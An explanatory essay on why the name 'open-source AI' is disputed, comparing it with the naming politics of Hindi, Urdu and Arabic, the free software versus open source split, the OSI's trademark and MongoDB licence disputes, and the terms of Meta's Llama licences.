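# The Definition of Open-Source AI: Political Motives, Competing Names and Legal Duties

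## Why similar things get different names, and what is released with an AI model

Open-source AI is a disputed name for artificial intelligence models whose developers publish some or all of what other people need to run, study and change them. The phrase comes from software, where an open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and pass on a program. An AI model has more parts than a program, and developers publish different parts on different terms. Some release only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and call the result open source. Others, including the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, reserve the name for releases that also include code and a description of the training data. The choice also has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the duties it places on other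 models.

Disputes of this kind are much older than computing. Scholars of naming have long observed that people can, for social, political or religious reasons, give different names to nearly identical things and the same name to quite different things. Languages are the usual examples, because linguists can measure how similar two forms of speech are regardless of what their speakers call them.

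### Hindi and Urdu, and the many Arabics

Hindi and Urdu speakers can easily hold an everyday conversation with each other. The Indian historian Tara Chand (1944), in *The Problem of Hindustani*, judged Urdu identical to modern Hindi in its sounds and word forms, and different only in its loanwords. But formal Hindi takes its learned vocabulary from Sanskrit and formal Urdu from Persian and Arabic, so a legal text in one can baffle a speaker of the other. The two also use different scripts. Writers and officials chose those scripts and loanwords, and over time Hindi came to stand for Hindus and Urdu for Muslims.

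Other people wanted one name for the same speech, for reasons just as political. *Can Urdu and Hindi be one language* describes a group formed in the 1920s that hoped an institution promoting both could halt the division between the languages and between the religious communities attached to them. Many of the group's members denied that there were two languages. They called the common speech "Hindustani", and Chand wrote as a supporter of it.

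Arabic is the standard example of the opposite pattern. From Morocco to Iraq, people grow up speaking regional dialects that differ in pronunciation, grammar and common words, and at school they learn a written standard that varies little from country to country. The American linguist Charles Ferguson gave this arrangement its English name in *Diglossia* (1959). People use a "high" variety for sermons, lectures and news broadcasts, and a "low" one with family, friends and waiters. They can rank the high variety so far above the low one that they stop acknowledging the low one. Ferguson reported that Arabs would say, in dialect, that someone who spoke dialect fluently did not know Arabic. Educated people often insisted that they never used dialect, but admitted it when asked how they spoke to their children or mothers.

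The distance between Arabic dialects is less settled than the usual accounts suggest. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes Moroccan Arabic as foreign to Levantines (people from Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours) and Iraqi Arabic as a puzzle for Egyptians. *The Mutual Intelligibility of Arabic Dialects* (Trentman and Shiri, 2020) reports a test in which native speakers heard recordings of about a minute each, by Moroccan, Egyptian, Palestinian and Saudi speakers and in the written standard, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each. The 55 people in the final sample scored 96 percent on their own dialect, 95 percent on the standard and 89 percent on unfamiliar dialects.

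The test was easy, since every passage described somebody's daily routine and listeners heard it twice. The researchers also dropped the lowest scorers, which removes careless clicking but may also remove people who understood little. Listeners would probably understand less of a fast quarrel or a technical lecture. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with calling ordinary talk "barely intelligible". Trentman and Shiri also cite recorded conversations between speakers of different dialects, where a word that differed between the two blocked understanding in only 10 of 64 cases. Often the listener already knew the word from the media or from friends. So the dialects differ considerably but share the name Arabic, and speakers of some pairs have much more trouble understanding each other than speakers of others.

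People often explain Arabic's single name by religion, and more exactly by a pan-Islamic identity that Arabic is supposed to express. This explanation has some merit. The Qur'an is in Arabic, and Ferguson noted the widespread belief that its language consists of the actual words of God and existed before the world did. The linguist Tetsuo Nishio, in *Language Nationalism and Consciousness in the Arab World*, adds that believers had to read the text in the original, because translation would distort it, and that religious scholars kept classical Arabic alive as their common language across the Islamic world. Without these scholars, regional written languages might have replaced the written standard, as they replaced Latin in Europe.

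That explains why a standard survived, but not why it led millions of dialect speakers to think of themselves as one people. According to Nishio, the sacred and scholarly standing of Arabic had no connection with Arab ethnicity before the nineteenth century. The people who connected the two were largely Christians. Christian Arabs from Syria and Lebanon learned Arabic printing from American Protestant missionaries, wrote almost all the grammars, dictionaries and encyclopedias that modernized the classical language, and moved to Egypt to found newspapers. To oppose Ottoman Turkey and the European powers, they needed something that Muslims and Christians of every region shared, and the written standard was the only thing available. The dialects were a problem for this project because the European powers could use them to justify dividing the region.

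Pan-Islamism fits the facts less well. Its supporters wanted to hold the Ottoman Empire together, Turks and Arabs alike, and rarely discussed the role of Arabic. When the Young Turks took power in 1908, they banned Arabic in the schools of Syria and Mesopotamia, so Muslim rulers did much to push Muslim Arabs towards a nationalism based on language. The leading theorist of this nationalism, Sati al-Husri, held that everyone who speaks Arabic belongs to the Arab nation. The Turkish article *Arapçanın Sekülerleştirilmesi ve Ulus İnşası* ("The Secularisation of Arabic and Nation-Building") also treats Arabic as a basis for a secular identity. It discusses al-Husri alongside the scholar Louis Cheikho, who traced Arab civilisation to a Christian past before Islam.

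Egypt and Malta, where the single name "Arabic" was challenged, help to separate the explanations, though not perfectly. In Egypt at the end of the nineteenth century, some scholars proposed making the Cairo dialect the national language, and nationalists who looked back to the Pharaohs played down Arabic altogether. Most Egyptians were Muslims then as now, so religion alone cannot explain why the name was open to dispute. In Malta, a form of Arabic did get its own name. Nishio attributes this to the island's border, its Latin alphabet and its freedom from the classical standard. But the Maltese are also mostly Catholic, so Malta fits the religious explanation equally well. Linguistic distance also plays a part, since Tunisians and Libyans understood only about 40 percent of Maltese in listening tests. The Christians of Lebanon are better evidence, because they kept the name "Arabic" although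 they were not Muslims.

Most plausibly, religion preserved the written standard of Arabic, and nationalism then gave people a reason to count every dialect as a version of it. Explaining the shared name by a religious motive alone would misidentify the people who chose it.

### Approval and legal effect

Names like "Arabic" and "Hindi" matter to people partly because of the feelings attached to them. In his 1938 paper *Persuasive Definitions*, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how speakers can use such feelings. He distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A speaker who gives a persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning without changing the emotive meaning, consciously or unconsciously aiming to redirect what people value.

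Stevenson's example is the word "culture". In it, a community calls people cultured when they are widely read and know the arts, and because it admires such people, the word gradually becomes praise. Then somebody who cares more for imagination than for reading says that true culture *means* imaginative sensitivity. The words "true" and "real" often signal this kind of redefinition. Listeners who accept it transfer their admiration to different people, and may think they have only learned what the word meant all along.

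"Open" is a word of this kind, as is "open source" among programmers. A company that publishes only a model's weights and calls them open source may be offering a persuasive definition, and so may a campaigner who replies that *true* open-source AI requires the training data. On Stevenson's account, neither is necessarily lying, since the purpose may be unconscious and the new definition may be a good one. The term originally described programs, and nobody had settled what it meant for something made by training on data, so anyone who applied it to AI had to choose a meaning.

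A name can affect money as well as approval. In the spring of 1886, a firm of New York merchants named Nix imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged the duty. The merchants paid under protest and sued for a refund, arguing that a tomato is a fruit. Their lawyer read dictionary definitions in court, and two witnesses from the produce trade testified that merchants gave "fruit" and "vegetables" no special meaning.

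In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the collector. Justice Horace Gray accepted that tomatoes, like cucumbers, are botanically the fruit of a vine. But in ordinary speech they are vegetables, which people grow in kitchen gardens and eat with the main part of dinner, not as dessert. The Court relied on ordinary speech because Congress had not defined "fruit" or "vegetable" and the trade had no special meaning for either word.

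The ruling settled what "vegetables" covered in one statute. The scientific classification didn't matter for that purpose, and botanists could go on calling the tomato a fruit. A name gains legal effect when legislators write it into a rule, and whether it applies then determines whether somebody owes money, a report or a safety test. This gives people who never cared about the word a reason to argue about it. If the statute includes its own definition, the court must follow it, even if engineers or campaigners use the word very differently.

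### How to tell why someone chose a name

Even if a name can bring approval or lift a duty, whoever chose it may have had other reasons. The history of Arabic contains several claims about motives, some stronger than others.

Al-Husri repeatedly stated in print the reason for counting all Arabic speakers as one nation, which is the best ordinary evidence of motive. The motive is less clear for Napoleon's army, which set up an Arabic press in Egypt in 1798 and addressed the population in Arabic rather than Turkish. Nishio attributes this to a French policy of befriending the Arabs against the Ottomans. That may be right, and the choice did serve that interest, but an army that wants Egyptians to understand its announcements will print them in Arabic anyway. The motive is also unclear for the European scholars who backed writing in the Egyptian dialect, and in some cases using Latin letters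 for it, towards the end of the nineteenth century. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, and a suspicious nationalist could see a plan to divide the Arabs. But Egyptian scholars were promoting the dialect in the same years for their own purposes, and we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

The same standard of proof should apply to disputes over open-source AI. If the people who chose a name said why, that reason is the starting point, and it counts for more if they gave it at the time, in private, or against their own interest. Stated reasons can still be partial or insincere, and other evidence may overturn them. The fact that a name served someone's interest is much weaker evidence of motive, because almost any name for a commercial product suits somebody, including people who had no part in choosing it. Alone, it shows only that the name was convenient for them. Suspicious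 timing is also weak evidence on its own, particularly in an industry with some release, lawsuit or bill every week. When interest and timing both suggest a motive and there is no apparent innocent explanation, suspicion is reasonable, but it should be described as suspicion.

### What a developer can release

An AI model reaches other people as a bundle, and the developer decides what goes into it:

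- Weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys ends up in these numbers. Whoever has them can run the model and retrain it for new purposes ("fine-tuning") at a small fraction of the cost.
- Code to run the model, also called inference code, together with the model's architecture and its tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. Without these the weights are a very large file of numbers.
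- Training code, which records how the developer produced the weights.
- Training data, or the means of collecting it again. Developers often hold this back, to protect a competitive advantage or other people's privacy.
- Documentation: test results, known faults, and sometimes a description of the training data in place of the data.
- A licence. This is permission and not a part of the model. It can allow everything, or forbid certain uses and certain users.

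The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written for governments, arranges the common combinations on a scale from closed to open. The table uses the report's levels and its examples, which date from early 2026, except for the example in the last row, which was added here.

| Level of access | What other people get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they cannot use the model directly | Flamingo (Google) |
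| Hosted access | Use through the developer's own application | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API, a connection for other programs | Use from within their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The same, plus some adaptation on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download and run on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
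| Weights, code and data, with use restrictions | Nearly everything, but the licence rules out some uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Weights, code and data with no use restrictions | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Most models that people call open source belong in the open-weight row of this scale, and Bengio and colleagues say that "open-weight" is the more accurate word for them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise says that calling advanced models "open-source" often overstates how much their developers have disclosed.

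A single scale, though, combines how many components a developer publishes with what the licence permits. DeepSeek released R1 without its training data but under the MIT licence, a short software licence with no limits on use. BigScience published far more of BLOOM but forbade a list of uses. The table puts BLOOM higher, but someone who cares mainly about freedom of use would put R1 higher, and no fact about the two models would prove that person wrong. The table also puts Llama 4 and R1 in the same row, although Meta's licence has restrictions and DeepSeek's does not.

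How open a model needs to be therefore depends on what it is used for, so people can define openness differently in good faith. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine the needs of researchers in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Scientists using a closed product cannot be sure that the model they tested in March is the one that answers in June. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60 percent between two versions released three months apart in 2023. Scientists also cannot tell whether an answer came from the model or from the hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it. Downloaded weights solve both problems, because the copy stays fixed and runs without those additions. Researchers can also see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. An open-weight release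 is therefore often enough for checking a result, but explaining why the model behaves as it does may require a fuller release, since the answer may lie in the training data.

### Why released weights matter for safety

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, and fix a fault for every user at once. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control over the published copies.

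A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, because people run it on their own machines. Users can fairly easily remove the safeguards, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or deleting the code that blocks such requests. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's refusals without noticing when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

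A licence is a poor substitute for these controls. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but people reportedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the licence terms.

Developers can build some defences into the weights themselves. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can work ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested for misuse by fine-tuning them for harm, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is reassuring about those models but is little evidence about later ones, and in early 2026 the best open-weight models were less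 than a year behind the best closed ones.

The same loss of control has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, speakers of a small language can adapt a model when its developer would not, and outside researchers can look for faults. Much of the argument is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. This measure is sensible, but each release can add a little to the risk left by the one before, so a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

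All of these safety properties come with the weights, whatever else the developer withholds and whatever the licence forbids. A model in the open-weight row of the table therefore raises the same difficulty as one in the last row for someone worried about misuse, although the two differ greatly for someone who wants to reproduce the training. If a legislator writes "open source" into a safety rule and means only the fullest kind of release, the rule will leave out most of the models that cannot be recalled.

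The comparison with languages is weaker here. An AI release has an identifiable publisher, a release date and a licence, while Arabic has none of these, and there is often no clear line between neighbouring dialects. Anyone can check whether a model's weights can be downloaded, whether the training code is included, and whether the licence bars a given use. Two people who disagree about what to call a release can therefore still agree on everything it contains, which speakers of Hindi and Urdu could seldom do for their languages. They would still have to decide how many items the name requires, and how full a description of the training data must be to count as one.

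## Free software and open source: one set of programs, two names

The older name comes from Richard Stallman, an American programmer who began campaigning for free software in 1983. The next year he launched GNU, an operating system that people could use without accepting anyone's proprietary terms. He objected to ordinary commercial software on moral grounds. If users cannot inspect or change a program, its developer controls what it does on their computers, and Stallman thinks nobody should have that power over other people.

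The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the test. A program is free if everyone who has a copy has four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: running the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: studying the program and changing it.
- Freedom 2: passing on copies.
- Freedom 3: passing on changed versions.

The list starts at zero because it had only three items until about 1990, when the GNU Project added the most basic one. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the text that programmers write and other software turns into machine instructions. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so companies may sell free programs, and a licence that bans commercial use does not qualify as free. The GNU Project calls all nonfree programs equally unethical, even those that nearly meet the definition.

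Many free programs also carry a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who passes the program on to give the next person the same freedoms. Stallman's movement wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL).

### The renaming of 1998

On 22 January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, announced that it would publish its browser's source code. Its chief executive credited an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, who flew to California to advise the company. During the trip, Raymond met a few sympathisers at VA Research, a maker of Linux computers, to discuss how to interest other businesses. Raymond dates the meeting to 3 February, but Christine Peterson, who also attended, dates it to 5 February.

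Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, and had thought of "open source software" earlier that week. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) recalls that a friend in public relations thought "open" was already overused. She was not a programmer and doubted that the group would take a new term from her, so her ally Todd Anderson used it in passing while discussing something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. At the end of the meeting, the group compared it with "free software" and "sourceware" and informally settled on it. Only about a tenth of Peterson's meeting notes concern the name.

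Peterson wanted a clearer name because newcomers thought "free software" referred to price, and explaining that it meant "free as in freedom, not free as in beer" turned the conversation to beer. She writes that the old name's political connotations were not the problem and that nobody raised them in the earlier discussions at Foresight.

Raymond (1999), in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, agrees that "free" was ambiguous but thinks most of the damage came from corporate managers associating "free software" with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He knew that this was unfair to Stallman's organisation, the Free Software Foundation, but considered the unfairness irrelevant. The association put buyers off, so the task was to "re-brand the product".

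The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A comment under Peterson's article, evidently by Raymond, endorses her version and adds that he had seen the meeting as the start of a marketing campaign. He had said little about this because programmers disliked the word "marketing". He also liked the new term for being "ideologically neutral". So Peterson and Raymond could support the same name for different reasons without anyone at the meeting noticing.

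Later summaries tend to keep only Raymond's reason for the name and leave out the reason given by the person who thought of it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, write that the term's creators wanted distance from the connotations of free software. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which Raymond and the programmer Bruce Perens founded in 1998, likewise contrasts the new label with the "philosophically- and politically-focused" old one. These summaries are good evidence about the people who promoted the name. Raymond's own admission is better evidence, since he made it within about a year and it was likely to annoy his fellow programmers.

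Raymond's political motive was unusual because he wanted a name with no politics in it. He and his allies gave the same programs a new name so that businesses would approve of them. This was the reverse of Stevenson's persuasive definition, which keeps the word and changes what it covers.

The term "open source" spread quickly. By the end of February Netscape and the technical publisher O'Reilly & Associates were using it. In April Tim O'Reilly, the publisher's head, held a meeting of leading developers he had announced as the "Freeware Summit", and within a week people were calling it the "Open Source Summit".

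### Stallman's reply

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman concedes that the two names cover almost the same programs, and that the name "open source" has persuaded many businesses to use and even write free software. He objects that it gives them no reason to stay if a company produces a proprietary program that is faster and more reliable than the free one. Someone who values open source because it produces good software should then switch, while someone who values freedom will refuse and help write a replacement.

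Stallman's hardest case is software that restricts what people can do with the films and music they buy. Developers could write it in the open, fix its faults together, and install it on devices that block altered versions. By a purely practical standard, the software would be an open-source success, but in Stallman's view this would only make the restrictions harder to escape.

How much the name matters then depends on how people behave, and Stallman gives examples of this but no measurements. He says nearly all distributors of GNU/Linux, the free operating system, add proprietary packages to it, and he links this to years of talk about open source that never mentioned freedom. That talk may be part of the cause, but distributors might have added the packages even if the name had stayed "free software", because their customers wanted them.

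Stallman also objects that the term "open source" is misleading. Its only natural meaning is that people can look at the source code, but its promoters meant something much stricter. The novelist Neal Stephenson and the state of Kansas both defined it in the natural way. "Free software" is ambiguous too, but one of its two natural meanings is the intended one, so a single explanation is enough. Programmers call software that meets only the weaker definition of open source "source available".

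Religious language often turns up in this dispute, but nobody in either camp appeals to a god or a scripture, and the two names don't correspond to two faiths as Hindi and Urdu came to do. The GNU Project uses a maxim about duty attributed to the Jewish sage Hillel ("If not now, when?") to describe the spirit in which Stallman began. O'Reilly advertised *Open Sources*, a 1999 collection of essays from both camps, as a "new gospel" for programmers from "spiritual leaders". *Whence the Source*, an O'Reilly article that Webster (1999) excerpted on the news site Linux Today, insults Stallman by calling him "impracticably messianic".

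Stallman regards free software as an ethical duty, and a note added to the GNU Project's *The GNU Manifesto* says the people behind "open source" promote "an amoral approach to the same field". People who write the same programs disagree about whether they must also give the moral reason for writing them. Members of both camps still work together on many projects, and Stallman reserves the word "enemy" for proprietary software.

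### What the two definitions cover

The Open Source Definition began as a document about free software. Perens had drafted guidelines on which programs could go into Debian, a free operating system assembled by volunteers. In February 1998 he removed the references to Debian, and the guidelines became the new definition. It now has ten clauses, most of which set conditions on the licence, whereas the four freedoms describe what users can do.

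The two definitions classify a few programs differently, partly because of that difference in form. Stallman knows of no free source code that would not qualify as open source, but he considers a few open-source licences too restrictive to be free. The licence of Open Watcom, a set of programming tools, does not let people make a changed version and use it privately. Some manufacturers also sell devices that run only the copies of a program that they have approved. The source code meets both definitions, but Stallman does not consider the copy in the device free, because the owner can't replace it.

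According to the GNU Project's *How Free Software and Open Source Relate as Categories of Programs*, "only a minuscule fraction" of open-source programs are not free. The estimate is credible because the GNU Project has more reason than open-source advocates to stress the differences. Counting devices instead of programs would give a larger share, since the same page reports that many Android devices were locked in this way in 2013.

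Three of the clauses became important when people applied the name to AI. Clause 5 rules out licences that discriminate against any person or group, and clause 6 rules out those that restrict any field of activity. In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens (1999) explains both with political examples. The University of California at Berkeley once released an electronic design program on terms that barred the South African police from using it. Perens found the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the ban remained after apartheid ended because everyone who built on the program had to keep the term. He adds that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be equally able to use open-source software, and that their arguments belong in Congress.

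Stallman's camp has an ethical purpose, but it reaches the same rule through freedom 0. In the GNU Project's view, only the user's purpose counts, not the developer's. A licence may not even make use conditional on obeying export controls, unless the controls are trivial. A developer who forbids military use, however good the reason, therefore can't call the program free software or open source. The same rule would exclude BLOOM, which has a list of banned uses.

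Perens says that criminal law already covers misuse. That is reasonable for a word processor, where a licence term would add little. It is less reassuring for a program that could help someone cause great harm before the police could act, although a licence wouldn't stop that person either.

Clause 2 requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to use when changing the program. Without this condition, a developer could publish deliberately scrambled code, or the output of a translating program, and claim to have complied. The preferred form is rarely in doubt for ordinary software, but for an AI model it might be the weights, which people alter by further training, or it might include the code and data that produced them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody had a clear answer when the organization took up the question.

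### Who owns the words

Raymond and Perens planned to give their definition legal force by registering "open source" as a certification mark, a kind of trademark that sellers may use only if their products meet a standard. Raymond feared that Microsoft or another large vendor would adopt the term and corrupt it, and wanted to be able to threaten legal action.

Perens applied for the trademark while he was president of Software in the Public Interest, Debian's legal home, and paid the fee himself, according to Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark*. He then left and assigned the trademark to Raymond, but his old organisation claimed to still own it. In November 1998, the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* announced that the new body's mission would include owning and defending the trademark.

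Seven months later, in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (1999), Raymond announced that the application to register "open source" as a trademark had lapsed. He added that the American trademark office would almost certainly have refused it because the phrase was "too descriptive". A company can own an invented word such as "Kodak", or "Apple" for computers, but it can seldom own a plain description of its product, because competitors need those words too. Raymond noted that the campaign had made this problem worse by bringing the phrase into common use. The board member Russ Nelson gives a more mundane account in *Serious trademark trouble* (2000). He writes that the office sent the application back and nobody acted on it, and that the board later concluded it could not have afforded to defend such a mark.

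The lawyer Kyle Mitchell checked the American trademark register for *"Open Source" Is Nobody's Property* (2020). The Open Source Initiative owns marks on its full name and on "Open Source Initiative Approved License", but the registrations disclaim any right to "open source" alone. Mitchell also found people using the phrase for software in 1993 and 1996, before Peterson thought of it. He isn't neutral, since he has been criticised for calling licences open source without the organisation's approval. He also concedes that the organisation might try a claim under state trademark law or for unfair competition. But its own 1999 announcement supports his main point.

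The Open Source Initiative can approve licences, publish a list of those it approves, and object when a company falsely claims its approval. But it has no trademark it could use to stop a company from calling a product open source, and legislators can define the phrase as they like. In 1999 it told supporters that they would have to rely on "market pressure", and asked them not to buy software wrongly described as open source.

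Stallman doubted that a trademark would have helped much. In the GNU Project's *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"*, he describes how the company Cygnus advertised two proprietary products by calling itself a leader in the open source market. The advertisement never called the products open source, but careless readers would assume they were.

### MongoDB's licence

A stronger challenge came from MongoDB, a company that wanted the organisation's approval. It makes a database that cloud companies can rent out to their customers over the internet. Ordinary copyleft does little about this, because it applies when someone hands over a copy, and these customers never receive one. A stricter licence, the AGPL, covers use over a network but requires only the source code of the program itself.

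In October 2018 MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz submitted a new licence for approval, the *MongoDB Server Side Public License, Version 1 (SSPL v1)* (2018). Under its section 13, anyone who offers the database as a service must publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including its management, monitoring and backup software. The published code must be enough for a user to run the same service.

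Reviewers on the organisation's mailing list replied that cloud companies could not comply, since they often have no right to publish other people's software. They also doubted that the licence met clause 9, which bars restrictions on other programs distributed alongside the licensed one. Horowitz sent a revised version in November that exempted parts of the operating system, and in February 2019 proposed narrowing the kinds of service covered. The Linux company Red Hat had by then dropped MongoDB over the licence, according to Packt's *MongoDB withdraws controversial Server Side Public License* (2019).

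Horowitz withdrew the submission in March (*Approval*, 2019). He still believed that the licence met the definition but accepted that the community did not support it. MongoDB kept the licence and promised to make clear on its website that the Open Source Initiative had not approved it.

Horowitz said his motive was that cloud companies were capturing the value of programs that smaller firms had paid to develop. In a message that January, he denied that MongoDB wanted to push customers into buying commercial licences, and said its business was mainly its own hosted database and subscriptions. His account answers the suspicion about licences but raises another, because a company that sells a hosted database gains if its rivals find it hard to host the same one.

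The case for calling MongoDB's licence, the SSPL, open source was stronger than the outcome suggests. Mitchell (2019), in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause*, calls it fundamentally different from the Commons Clause, a licence term that forbids selling the software, and thinks the open-source community wasted a rare opportunity. The SSPL's terms give that view some support, because MongoDB banned no business outright. It asked for published code in return, as copyleft licences always have, though it wanted far more code than they do.

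The best evidence against the licence came from Elastic, a search software company that adopted it in January 2021 and explained that it could now "restrict cloud service providers from offering our software as a service". The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* quotes this as a breach of clause 6. If companies choose a condition because they think rivals cannot meet it, the condition works much like a ban.

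The Open Source Initiative never formally rejected MongoDB's licence, and no court considered it. MongoDB withdrew its request for approval because too few people supported the licence, and Red Hat had made its own decision two months earlier. The Initiative's authority therefore depended heavily on other companies and programmers caring about the same rules.

In a 2021 statement, the Open Source Initiative's board wrote that a company "may not" claim or imply that software under an unapproved licence is open source, and called doing so "deception". *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (Mitchell, 2021) attacked the statement. "May not" was too strong as a claim about trademark law, but fair as a warning about how many programmers would react. The board mocked the title of Elastic's announcement, "Doubling Down on Open", but the Open Source Definition has no test for the word "open" on its own.

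## Meta's Llama and the label "open source"

MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative for its approval, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used the name "open source" without asking. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced them with the words "Open source drives innovation". Fortune (2023) pointed out the same day that a clause in the licence excluded some of Meta's rivals.

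The label "open source" caught on anyway. Nearly three years later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) still refers to "the open source Llama model family". Researchers are often more careful. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) calls Llama "open-weight", although its table gives Llama the same tick as OLMo, whose developer also publishes the training data.

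### What the Llama licences allow

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets most people use, copy, change and pass on the model without paying. The best-known exception concerns very large companies. Meta introduced it with Llama 2 and kept it in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which covers the models released in April 2025.

The exception applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released a given version of Llama. Meta counts the users of all their products, including those that don't contain Llama, although people often summarise the rule by saying that Llama is free for applications with fewer than 700 million monthly users. A start-up that later grows to a billion users keeps its rights to that version but would need permission for the next. A company that was already above the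 limit has no rights to the version, even for research, unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion".

Other terms apply to everyone. Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who trains another model on Llama's output and releases that model must begin its name with "Llama". Until Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta banned people from using the output to improve rival language models. A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property, loses the licence, so a novelist whose books were in the training data would have to stop using the model before suing over them.

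The licence also requires compliance with a separate acceptable-use policy. The Llama 4 version, which AboutCode reproduces in its database of licences, bans spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work, among many other things. Anyone who builds a system on Llama must also tell users about the system's known dangers.

This policy also grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Both published Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole release. Those excluded may still use products that others have built on the models. Meta had told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

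### What Meta withheld

The Llama 3.2 licence covers the weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, to the extent that Meta distributes them. It doesn't mention training data. Paris and colleagues give Llama as an example of models that developers call open while limiting their use or withholding the training code or data.

Meta disclosed the kinds of data it used. The model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* mentions public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. This helps people judge whether their own posts were used, but it isn't enough information to rebuild the model. Meta also trained the published Llama 4 models partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta disclosed neither the details of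 that process nor a release date for Behemoth, the family's largest model, with nearly two trillion parameters.

Meta said that safety concerns kept it from publishing the data. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) suggests two other reasons. One is that Meta trained on posts that users had shared only with their contacts, but the outlet offers no evidence for this, and the Llama 4 card mentions only public posts. The other, copyright, is more convincing. Authors and publishers were suing Meta, and the New York Times had reported that the company acknowledged internally that its data included copyrighted work. A full list of the training texts would have helped the plaintiffs. Meta therefore had a strong interest in secrecy apart from safety, though this doesn't show that its stated reason was false.

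### Meta's case for the name

Zuckerberg made the fullest case in an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, which began well behind the closed versions of the Unix operating system and became the standard for cloud computing and most phones. Developers who download a model can train it on their own data, keep that data private, and continue using the model if its maker changes the price or the rules.

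Mark Zuckerberg openly said that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people would examine them for faults. He said secrecy would not keep weights from hostile states, since spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He also argued that if AI was widely available, large institutions could use it to defend themselves against smaller bad actors.

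Much of this is true of Llama under Meta's actual licence. A hospital or a small company gets nearly all the benefits described in the letter, because it is far below the user threshold and doesn't want to do anything the licence bans.

A serious argument for the list of banned uses is that, once a developer has published the weights, a licence is one of the few ways it can still object to a harmful use. BigScience, a research collaboration with no product to sell, put similar bans on BLOOM. Paris and colleagues describe OpenRAIL, a family of licences of this type, as a way to prevent misuse while keeping many of the advantages of openness. Programmers wrote the rule against use restrictions for ordinary software, and it may be wrong for language models.

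Meta's last argument was about who gets to define open-source AI. When the Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, a Meta spokesperson told SiliconANGLE that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that the older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models.

### The licence and the missing data

The Open Source Initiative objected to the name within days of Llama 2's release. It welcomed the wider access, but wrote that the licence was not open source because some companies could not freely use the model commercially and because the acceptable-use policy ruled out certain purposes. The Open Source Definition has barred both kinds of discrimination since 1998. The later exclusion of Europeans is a third example of such discrimination. The organisation had no definition of open-source AI in 2023, but its objection did not depend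 on one.

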